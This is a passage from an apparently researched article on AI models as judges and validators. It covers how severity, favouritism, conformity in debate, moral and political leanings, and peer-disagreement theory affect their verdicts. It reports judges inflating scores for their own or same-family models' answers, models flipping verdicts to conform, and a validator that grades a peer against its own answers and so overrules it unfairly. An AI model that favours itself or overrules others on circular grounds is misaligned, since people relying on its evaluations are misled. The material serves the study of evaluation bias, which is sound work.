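| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 75.1% |

All four judges followed true hints more often than false ones, so they weren't deferring blindly. But under the break-even rule for overrides, a judge that is right about 75% of the time must follow true hints three times as often as false ones to keep its accuracy. Sonnet barely met this threshold, while Opus followed true hints only 1.7 times as often. Opus was the most accurate judge without hints and the least accurate with them.

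In a test of remedies, a one-line warning not to rely on earlier verdicts reduced Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced helpful ones from 30% to 12%. Sonnet reversed less often overall, which resembles a change of criterion.

### Swapping the roles

Each of these experiments changes the situation of a single validator. When two systems regularly overrule each other, the same approach can show whether the asymmetry comes from the systems or from their roles. A researcher keeps the work fixed, swaps the two systems' roles, and checks whether the pattern follows the role or the system.

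Li and colleagues had each model judge the same cases in both roles, so their results allow a test of this kind even though the models weren't pitted against each other. The gap in the table is how much more often a model attributes fault to the executor when it is the auditor than when it is the executor.

| Cases | Executor | Auditor | Executor blames itself | Auditor blames executor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
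| Planner | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% | 62% | 17 |
| Planner | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1 | 39% | 65% | 26 |
| Human user | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-4B | 95% | 80% | −15 |
| Human user | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.1 | 55% | 99% | 44 |

In the planner cases, whichever model is the auditor blames the executor more, so the pattern depends on the role. It depends mostly on the system in the human-user cases, where GPT-5.1 blames the executor more even when GPT-5.1 is the executor.

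The two gaps in each pair can be split into two parts:

role effect = average of the two gaps

system effect = half the difference between them

For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the role effect is 21.5 points and the system effect is 4.5. For GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-4B, the role effect is 14.5 points and the system effect is 29.5. When GPT-5.1 audits Qwen, the gap is 44 points, two thirds of which comes from the difference between the models. Someone who saw only that audit might attribute the gap to the strictness of auditors.

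In a working system, swapping the roles usually also changes the work being judged, because the new executor writes something different. A clean test would save both systems' outputs and have each system judge all of them in both roles. It would also need ground truth to show whether the overrides that depend on role fix errors or introduce them.

### When a change of criterion is reasonable

A validator should be stricter in roles where missing an error does more harm than raising a false alarm. An auditor that makes the last check before a release, for example, can reasonably reject work that an early reviewer would let through.

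Expectations about how much of the work is faulty can also justify a change in strictness. *Contextual Information Allocation in Shared-State Cognitive Models* (2026) notes that both rewards and prior probabilities can shift the point at which people say they recognise something in a memory test. However, such a shift can inflate test scores. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of AI assessments of building damage, points out that a model can score higher on a test with many severe cases just by reporting severe damage more readily, even if it has become no better at recognising it.

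Chen and colleagues calculated when the extra strictness that comes with a detailed procedural record is worthwhile. If half the work is faulty, a missed error must be about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only one item in ten is faulty, it must be 135 times as harmful. Both figures rest on the same four missed errors.

The records gave the auditors no reason to change their criterion, since they changed neither the consequences of an error nor the chance of a fault. The audit of an unrelated mathematics problem gave them little or none. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also gave the verifiers a good reason to be lenient, by telling them that errors were very rare and that reviewers faced more criticism for false alarms than for misses. False rejections fell by 13.9 points for Ministral, 4.1 for Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, though the last drop could be chance. The unrelated audit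 had lowered them by 8.8, 4.0 and 3.6 points, so it affected the two Qwen models about as much as the good reason did, or more.

An expert's verdict, by contrast, can be real evidence. If a judge is right 75% of the time, an expert is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the expert is right in about 86% of their disagreements, so the judge should usually defer. Brown and colleagues' hints were false about three times out of four, but the judges could not have known that in advance. Deferring is much harder to justify once a judge has counted 200 correct records in the database.

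The consequences of errors can't justify actor-observer asymmetry in the same way. They affect how much suspicion is enough to reject a piece of work, but the question in Li and colleagues' experiment was what had caused a failure. If the executor and the auditor have the same evidence, the most likely cause is the same for both.

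## Twelve judges scoring the same essays

A judge that gives scores can be strict or lenient, like one that accepts or rejects. Its severity is how strictly it scores overall, after accounting for the quality of the work. Suppose two systems grade each other and one takes 100 points off everything it grades. It will seem biased against the other system, even if it would take the same 100 points off a third system's work or its own.

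In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured severity by having 12 language models each score the same 977 essays three times. Brazilian students had written the essays as practice for ENEM, a national exam that scores five skills from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a maximum of 1000. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The table shows seven of the 12 judges.

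| Judge | Average score compared with the human scores | Correlation with the human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart, and all of the 12 judges except Nova 2 Lite differed from the human scores by more than a margin set in advance. Yet all 12 had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting a constant, such as 200 points, from all of a judge's scores doesn't change its correlation, so a developer who chooses a judge by correlation learns nothing about its severity.

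The human scores came from essay-correction websites that don't record who marked what, so they are a rough standard. For a better standard, Sunkavalli used 1,400 English essays that two trained people had each scored. The two people's averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the AI judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will usually spread more widely than two people, but after adjusting for that, the AI judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people did.

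On the Brazilian essays, differences in the judges' severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores. Differences between the essays and their topics accounted for 60.2%, and disagreements between judges about particular essays accounted for 14.3%. Most of the rest, 7.8%, was variation between repeated runs. Averaging several runs reduces only the variation between runs, so it makes a severe judge's scores more stable but no less severe.

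A new version of a model can have a very different severity. The step from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, while the step from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. The other three version changes moved scores by −71, +45 and −19. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its students' writing apparently collapse. Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would leave agreement with people unchanged, but agreement changed in four of the five cases. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually reveal the four larger shifts, though the smallest would take about 100. (All the judges ran on one hosting service, so its software may have caused part of the change.)

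Newer judges also differ in strictness even when their accuracy is similar. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* (2026) compared 60 judge designs, whose accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. On one group of items, the leniency rate was 0% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. More detailed prompts made judges stricter, but more reasoning effort made no difference.

### Separating quality from severity

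When every judge scores every essay, simple averages are enough to compare their severity. If judges score different work, a low average could mean either a strict judge or weak essays. The many-facet Rasch model separates the two, provided the judges' workloads overlap. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* credits it to Linacre (1989), who built on the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, apply it to AI judges in this form:

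log [P(c + 1) ÷ P(c)] = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold

P(c) is the probability that the judge gives a score of c, and P(c + 1) is the probability of the next score up. The left side is therefore the logarithm of the odds that the judge gives the higher of two neighbouring scores. Each term on the right raises or lowers those odds:

- Quality belongs to the piece of work and is the same for every judge.
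- Severity belongs to the judge and is the same for every piece of work.
- Difficulty belongs to the dimension the judge is scoring. High marks for argument may be harder to get than high marks for spelling.
- The threshold belongs to the step between the two scores. Going from 4 to 5 may take more than going from 2 to 3.

Suppose two judges each score three essays many times, and every score is a 3 or a 4.

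| Essay | Judge A gives a 4 | Judge B gives a 4 | A's odds | B's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | 20% | 6% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 16 |

The judges disagree on every essay, but B's odds are always a quarter of A's. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so B is 1.39 units more severe than A. If we set the difficulty, the threshold and the average severity to zero, A's severity is −0.69 and B's is +0.69. The essays' qualities are then 0.69, −0.69 and −2.08. For essay 1, A's log-odds are 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39, which is 4 to 1, and B's are 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, which is 1 to 1. The same calculation gives the other four percentages, so the difference in severity explains the whole disagreement.

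We had to choose where to put zero on the scale, because adding 1 to every quality and every severity would leave the predictions unchanged. The scores alone therefore show how much stricter B is than A, but not whether B is too strict or A too lenient.

### Harsher toward one system than toward others

A judge that is equally harsh on every system can't change their ranking, because it lowers all their scores by the same amount. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), however, five judges scored the same models' answers to a set of conversations, and three different models came first depending on the judge. Qwen tied for first by its own scores but came last by the panel's. Chance may explain some of this, but a judge can also be harsher on one author than on others.

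To detect this, researchers add a term for each pairing of judge and author, called a judge-by-author interaction:

log [P(c + 1) ÷ P(c)] = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold − interaction

A positive interaction means the judge scores that author more harshly than its general severity predicts, and a negative one means it scores that author more generously.

| | System X | System Y | System Z |
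|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other four judges | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Judge C | 65 | 55 | 33 |
| Gap | −15 | −15 | −27 |

Judge C gives all three systems lower scores than the other judges do. Its scores for X and Y suggest that it is generally 15 points harsher, which would put Z at 45. C scored Z 12 points below that, and this difference is the interaction. If C had given Z 45, there would be no sign of favouritism, although Z would still have its lowest score.

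The average must leave out C's own scores. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) shows that including a judge's own scores in a five-judge average shrinks every gap between that judge and the average by 20%, so the extra 12 points would look like 9.6.

Students wrote the essays in Sunkavalli's audit, so the audit couldn't test whether judges favour particular AI systems. Researchers have long used similar tests on human examiners. Eckes studied raters of a German language exam and found that they differed strongly in severity but, as a group, showed no gender bias. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine language models to rate hateful comments and tested whether each model's severity varied with the group a comment attacked. They found a significant interaction in 82 of 126 pairings of model and group. All nine models rated comments attacking Muslims as more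 hateful than their general severity predicted.

The interaction can also vary so much between judges that averaging hides it. The ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* showed no significant self-preference on average, but the standard deviation of self-preference across judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points on the 7-point scale.

Asking a judge to choose between two answers removes the effect of severity, which counts equally against both answers, but not the effect of favouritism. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimate GPT-4's preference for models from its own provider at 0.41 in log-odds, which would raise the favoured model's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 60%. They give no range of uncertainty, and their full correction raised the ratings of the provider's models,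 whereas removing favouritism should lower them. The correction also adjusted for answer length and order, which could explain the rise, but the estimate still needs confirmation.

A judge that uses less of the scale than others do can produce an interaction without favouring any system. Suppose people give three systems 80, 60 and 40, and the judge gives them 70, 60 and 50. It scores the best system lower than people do and the worst system higher, but it would do the same for any other work of the same quality.

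Some real judges do this. On the Brazilian essays, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of that difference comes from errors in the human scores, which push some essays into the top and bottom groups. To avoid this, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one person's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other person's. The pattern held in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the last.

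*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by estimating each judge's severity and how steeply its scores rise with the human scores. It then checks whether each judge gives extra points to its own answers or to those of other models in its family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave extra points to both.

### A panel can share an error

The main objection to this approach is that, without an outside standard, it measures each judge's severity against the panel. If the whole panel is too strict, a judge that scores like the others will appear neutral.

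The 12 essay judges averaged about 88 points below the human scores. Measured against that average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would seem 32 points too lenient, although its scores were 56 points below the human ones. Six of the 12 judges would seem lenient, although only one was lenient relative to the human scores. The gap between the most lenient and most severe judges would still be 219 points, so using this average as the baseline doesn't affect comparisons of the judges' severity.

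Sachdeva and Boudol found the same problem in ratings of hateful comments. All nine models rated comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. A scale based only on the models' ratings, with their average severity set at zero, would have hidden this shared tendency.

Judges can also share errors unrelated to overall severity. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of wordiness correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Adding more judges with the same tendency wouldn't correct it. When Cong and colleagues fitted the Rasch model separately to people and to 17 AI judges, the two panels' estimates of the quality of 1,600 news summaries correlated at only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when they used only expert human raters and the larger AI models, so weak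 raters explain part of the disagreement, but removing severity didn't make the panels agree about quality.

Shared errors can affect the interaction test too. If the other four judges all overrate system Z by 12 points, judge C will look biased against Z even though C is the only judge treating the three systems alike.

### Pulling judges toward the average

One response is to accept the panel's average as the best available standard and adjust each judge toward it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, a paper from the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, tried this with ten models that judged pairs of answers, including their own. Each judge's verdicts produced an Elo rating for every model, as in chess. After each comparison,

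change in rating = K × (result − expected result)

K is normally fixed, but the researchers trained a small neural network to adjust K and the recorded result for each comparison, so that every judge's ratings moved toward the average of all ten. The network used no human verdicts. On 100 new prompts, the typical spread between judges' ratings fell from 194 points to 71. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

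The unadjusted average of the ten judges did even better, with a correlation of 0.89. Anyone who can afford to run all ten would probably do better to average their ratings. The adjustment is more useful for someone who can run only one judge after the training. (The correlations compare ratings of just ten models, so they are imprecise.)

An accurate judge can lose accuracy when it moves toward a less accurate average. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a simplified version of their method:

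new bias = a × old bias + (1 − a) × average bias

Suppose a is one half. If one judge scores a model 6 points too high and another scores it 6 points too low, their average bias is zero and both errors fall to 3. But if nine judges score it 6 points too high and a tenth is exactly right, the average bias is 5.4. The nine errors fall only to 5.7, and the accurate judge is now off by 2.7. The total error stays at 54 points. Zhang and colleagues prove that the adjustment can't increase the total error in their simplified model, but the total doesn't fall when no judge errs in the opposite direction. They acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share.

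They also tested a version of the network without information about how closely each answer resembled the judge's own. The spread between judges fell slightly further, to 66 points, but the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, well below its starting value. The judges agreed more but were less accurate, which Zhang and colleagues call a "false consensus".

### High agreement and misleading reliability scores

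Judges can also agree because they all see the same misleading material. Many tests of AI agents use a language model to play the customer. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study in which agents' success rates at retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. If a simulated customer is unrealistically polite or asks too many questions, a panel may agree perfectly on how well the agent served it, but that agreement doesn't show how the agent would handle real customers.

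Reliability statistics can mislead even with a single judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against lists of ten points, and analysed the 180 with usable verdicts. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20, a common statistic that measures how consistently the items in a test rank the people who take it, was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. Claude's mediocre KR-20 is therefore not evidence that it judged unreliably.

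KR-20 mainly reflected how much the answers varied in quality. In simulations with Claude's overall error rate of 4.7%, Zhu could move KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing the mix of answers. With one judge and one prompt, the data alone cannot separate the judge's errors from the properties of the answers. Comparing Claude's verdicts with the correct ones did separate them, and showed that Claude accepted 10.4% of the missing points but rejected only 0.1% of those present.

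### Outside anchors

Having people score a sample of the work, and using their scores to anchor the scale, answers the objection more directly. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's average gap from the human scores on 100 essays, then subtracted that gap from its scores on other essays. This lowered the typical error from 191 points to 160. Ten essays were enough to lower it to 167.

The correction matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged by the human scores. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. About a quarter of the decisions were still wrong because correcting a judge's severity doesn't remove its disagreements with human scorers about particular essays. One correction may not fit every skill, which is why *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) recommends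 estimating bias separately for each trait.

Anchors can show which errors the judges share. Hossain and colleagues used trusted examples as anchors and found that, in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only if they ignored shared errors. But an anchor is less useful if its makers have the same biases as the judges. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proposes a way to measure that overlap, but every real panel tested so far has failed the method's preliminary check.

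A test for favouritism needs anchors from each system. Suppose people score the answers from X, Y and Z in the earlier example. If they give 80, 70 and 60, judge C is 12 points harsher toward Z than its severity explains. If they give 80, 70 and 48, C is 15 points too strict with all three systems, and the other four judges are favouring Z.

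## Moral disagreements with no answer key

Trained people mostly agree about how good an essay is, so their scores can be used to check an AI essay judge. They agree much less about who was wrong in a family quarrel. If two AI systems disagree about that, there is no outside score to determine which of them should prevail.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) studied such disagreements using 1,000 stories from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was at fault. The stories were the ones that had most divided the forum's commenters. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated them, mostly in pairs. Each model had to choose one of five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the story gives too little information to judge.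 The researchers told the models to care more about the correct verdict than about agreement.

### Who prevails depends on the protocol

In a synchronous debate, each model gives its first verdict without seeing the other's. If they disagree, each reads the other's verdict and reasoning, then answers again, for up to four rounds. In a round-robin debate, the models take turns, so the second reads the first's verdict before giving its own.

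These are the results of the synchronous debates, as shares of all 1,000 stories.

| Pair | Same verdict in the first round | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 66.1% | GPT 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

GPT seems to dominate both of its opponents, though it often deferred to them immediately in the round-robin debates. When Claude went first, nearly 90% of its debates with GPT ended in the first round because GPT gave the same verdict, compared with only about 40% when GPT went first.

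The two models agreed on 66% of the stories when neither had seen the other's verdict. When GPT answered second, it agreed with Claude far more often than that, but when Claude answered second, it agreed with GPT far less often. Seeing GPT's verdict may therefore have made Claude less likely to agree with it, though the round-robin prompt also differs slightly from the synchronous one.

A count of changed verdicts would miss much of GPT's deference. In a round-robin debate, GPT gives its first verdict after reading Claude's, so if it defers to Claude, there is no change to record. Detecting this requires getting GPT's verdict before it sees Claude's.

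### Inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the debates to separate two tendencies. Inertia is a model's tendency to repeat its own previous verdict, and conformity is its tendency to adopt a verdict that another model has already given. Each time a model answers, every possible verdict gets a score:

score = model's leaning + story's pull + inertia + (conformity to earlier rounds × earlier count) + (conformity within the round × current count)

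The model's leaning is its preference for the verdict across all stories, and the story's pull is how strongly the story favours the verdict, regardless of the model. Inertia applies only to the verdict the model gave in the previous round. The two counts are how often other models have given the verdict in earlier rounds and in the current one. The probability of a verdict is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all five verdicts.

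The estimates are easier to read as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. GPT's inertia of 8.31 means that, all else equal, its odds of giving a verdict are 8.31 times as high if it gave the same verdict in the last round.

| Model | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds | Conformity within the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

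Suppose a model finds two of five verdicts equally plausible and rules out the rest. In a synchronous debate, it has already chosen the first and its opponent has chosen the second. For GPT, inertia multiplies the odds of the first verdict by 8.31, and conformity multiplies the odds of the second by 1.30. The odds that GPT keeps its verdict are therefore 6.4 to 1, a probability of 86%. If GPT instead goes second in a round-robin debate, it has no previous verdict to repeat, and the odds that it adopts its opponent's are 9.2 to 1.

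| Model | Keeps its verdict in round 2, synchronous | Adopts the first speaker's verdict in round 1, round-robin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74% | 84% |

GPT has the highest figure in both columns, so it looks like the most stubborn of the three models under one protocol and the most deferential under the other, even though its view of the story doesn't change.

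High inertia may reflect a firm view of each story rather than stubbornness. The equation has a term for each model's leaning and one for each story's pull, but none for a particular model's view of a particular story. If GPT repeats a firm view of a story every round, that counts as inertia. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen had each model judge the same stories alone, GPT's verdicts matched its first-round debate verdicts about 86% of the time, Claude's 71% to 78% and Gemini's about 54%. (Gemini's figure is low partly because the different prompt strongly affected its verdicts.) The models rank in the same order on inertia. So GPT would often have given the same verdict again even if it had never seen its first answer.

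The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact ratios. When the researchers allowed for differences between individual debates, GPT's inertia fell from about 8.6 to 6.1, but the order of the three models stayed the same for both inertia and conformity within the round. They ran each debate only once, and all three models are now old.

Instructions can change these tendencies. All three models changed their verdicts more often when a prompt made agreement as important as correctness, though GPT still changed least. Agreement also increased in both of GPT's pairings, according to the researchers' own figures, although they report that the prompt didn't increase it. When GPT debated Gemini, for example, the share of debates that ended without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3%.

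Speaking order affects other models differently. DeepSeek-V3.2 had about as much inertia as GPT, but its conformity within the round was about 0.5, meaning that an earlier speaker's verdict roughly halved the odds that DeepSeek would choose it.

### Different moral leanings

The models disagree partly because they count different things as moral reasons. In the debates, GPT appealed more often to personal autonomy, consent and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini put more weight on empathy and constructive dialogue. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT's values when they changed their verdicts. GPT's arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have changed their verdicts first and found reasons to match.

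Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared 21 models from six companies using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each model rated 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one scene about loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those from an earlier survey of Americans.

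On average, the models rated offences against care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings. OpenAI's models rated disloyalty especially leniently, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human average. For almost every company, the larger and newer models were further from that average. Kirgis calls the results preliminary because they rest on few questions and a single human sample.

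Such differences could produce lopsided overrides that a general measure of severity wouldn't explain. For example, an OpenAI validator might reject another model's verdicts whenever they depend on loyalty and accept the rest. That would be a consistent disagreement about values, even if the validator had no preference for its own text or for OpenAI.

More reasoning doesn't clearly remove the differences between models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on 100 moral scenarios. Each model judged every scenario with reasoning off (or at its lowest setting) and with it on, and named the ethical framework it had used. Gemini labelled about 59% of its answers utilitarian (based on consequences). GPT-5.5 without reasoning labelled 41% deontological (based on duties or rules) and 30%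 utilitarian.

Without reasoning, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios and disagreed on 21. On those 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 pairs of models agreed without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with it. But Madur selected these scenarios because the models disagreed on them, so if verdicts vary at all between runs, agreement would tend to rise on a second attempt even without reasoning. On four of the other 79, one model dissented with reasoning. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

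Reasoning changed which framework the model named in 9% to 19% of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the verdict in only 1% to 9%. The framework a model names is therefore a weak guide to how it reached its verdict.

### Two models and nearly 500 elections

Models split even more sharply on political choices. Convovo, a design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, studied nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the researchers asked SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol who to vote for and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. They picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races, which the first two figures nearly guarantee.

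The split may partly reflect what the models searched for, rather than their own values. Both could search the web, and GPT looked more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok looked more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* describes a follow-up on 30 races with web search turned off. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times. Grok made no choice in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three. So Grok's preference for Republicans depended largely on what it searched for and found, while GPT's preference for Democrats mostly remained without search. Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (small chunks of text) that the researchers couldn't see or remove, and these may have contained instructions.

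OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the developer interface and forced a choice, whereas ChatGPT declines such requests. An audit of real accounts partly supports this. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that before the election, ChatGPT named a better match in only two of 576 answers to questions about voting. In the week or so afterwards, when asked who the user should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616 answers, mostly in favour of Democrats.

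The objection is weaker for validators because developers usually run them through the same kind of interface and require a definite verdict. These conditions are much closer to Convovo's test than to an ordinary chat.

The Princeton audit also used validators. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated how far each answer favoured one party, without knowing whether ChatGPT had used its memory of the user. If both judges lean the same way, they could misplace the neutral point, as with the essay judges, but this wouldn't distort the comparison between answers with and without memory.

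### Do models argue better for what they believe?

If a developer has two models argue and a third decide, the outcome may depend on whether each debater believes in the side it argues for. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded four models' answers to 300 moral and political questions and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the wording changed. The models then debated these questions in front of a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, each model argued each side, and all four were more successful when they argued for their original answer.

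However, when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments written by the same model, it rated those *against* that model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold takes more elaborate arguments.

The judge's own views may explain both results better. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing. If it shares most of the debaters' moral views, it will often already favour the side a debater believes in. The debater would then win more often on that side without arguing any better. One could test this by recording the judge's views before the debates too, and counting only the questions on which it disagreed with the debater.

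Speaking order mattered here as well. When the debaters took turns before a separate judge, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. In the debates about Reddit stories, by contrast, going first helped against GPT or Gemini because the second model tended to adopt the first one's verdict.

### When a peer disagrees

Philosophers use the term "peer disagreement" for the problem of how much a person's confidence should drop when someone equally likely to be right disagrees with them. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads and have been right equally often in the past. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the other's answer as about as likely to be right as their own.

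This is a conciliatory view. Adam Elga defends a general version in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before you work out the answer, you can estimate how likely you are to be right if the two of you turn out to disagree. Once you do disagree, that should be your confidence that you're right. For a yes-or-no question, suppose a validator is right with probability a and a proposer with probability b. If their errors are independent and neither answer is likelier at the outset,

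chance that the validator is right when they disagree = a(1 − b) ÷ [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

If the validator and proposer are equally accurate, the validator has a 50% chance of being right when they disagree. If the validator is right 90% of the time and the proposer 60%, the chance is 86%. A conciliatory view therefore doesn't require a good validator to defer to a poor proposer.

Thomas Kelly defends a steadfast view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). If the friend who got $43 did the sum correctly, she has a good reason for her answer and the other friend has only a bad one, so on Kelly's view she may keep her confidence. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly gives the disagreement itself more weight, but the original evidence still counts, so the person who judged it correctly may not have to revise their view as much as the person who didn't.

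The two sides also disagree about how to assess the other person. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011) defends Independence, the principle that when you assess someone's reliability on a disputed question, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning that led you to your own answer. Otherwise the first friend could argue that because the share is $43, the second friend must have made a mistake and she can ignore him, and he could dismiss her in the same way.

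Independence still allows her to discount his answer if he is drunk or has a worse record at arithmetic. She can also discount it if the share he calculated is more than the whole bill, since she doesn't need her own calculation to see that it is wrong.

In *Disagreement and the Burdens of Judgment* (2013), Kelly objects that the principle can make people set aside evidence they should use. Someone with overwhelming evidence that the Holocaust happened can use that evidence when deciding how far to trust a person who denies it happened.

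### A validator that marks its own dispute

Suppose a validator and a proposer are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. They give the same answer 68% of the time, when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%). If the validator uses its own verdicts as the answer key, the proposer will score 68% and the validator 100%. The validator will then overrule the proposer in every disagreement, although it is right in only half of them. If the proposer's answers were the key instead, the scores would be reversed and the validator would look weaker.

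Elga makes a similar argument against giving your own opinion extra weight. If you sided with yourself in every disagreement with a peer, you would eventually conclude that you had the better record, without ever checking an answer.

Kelly's view could excuse the validator if its reasoning was sound, but people can't tell that from a log of overrides, and the same excuse could be made for two systems with opposite verdicts. Independence is therefore the better rule for designing a validator, whatever its merits as a theory of rational belief, because people can check whether the validator's distrust of the proposer rests on evidence from outside the dispute. A validator that follows this rule might give way when it shouldn't, even with a decisive argument, but it can reduce that risk by showing the argument to a person or running a test.

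Moral disputes are harder because disagreement on one question usually comes with disagreement on others. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about most of the related moral questions. Ann already thinks Beth is usually wrong about these questions, so she doesn't consider Beth a peer, and Elga's view doesn't require Ann to give Beth's opinion equal weight. If Ann set aside the related questions along with abortion, she might have too little evidence left to judge Beth's reliability.

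If a validator distrusts a proposer because of the proposer's record on 100 other moral questions, but it graded those answers by its own framework, its reasoning is still circular. In that case neither system has shown that it is more reliable, so the validator should report the disagreement and leave the decision to a person.

### What can still be tested

Even without an answer key, a developer can check whether a verdict depends on something that shouldn't matter. The simplest thing to test is speaking order. Both models give a verdict alone, then debate twice, with each going first once. If the winner changes with the order, the result is weak evidence about the story.

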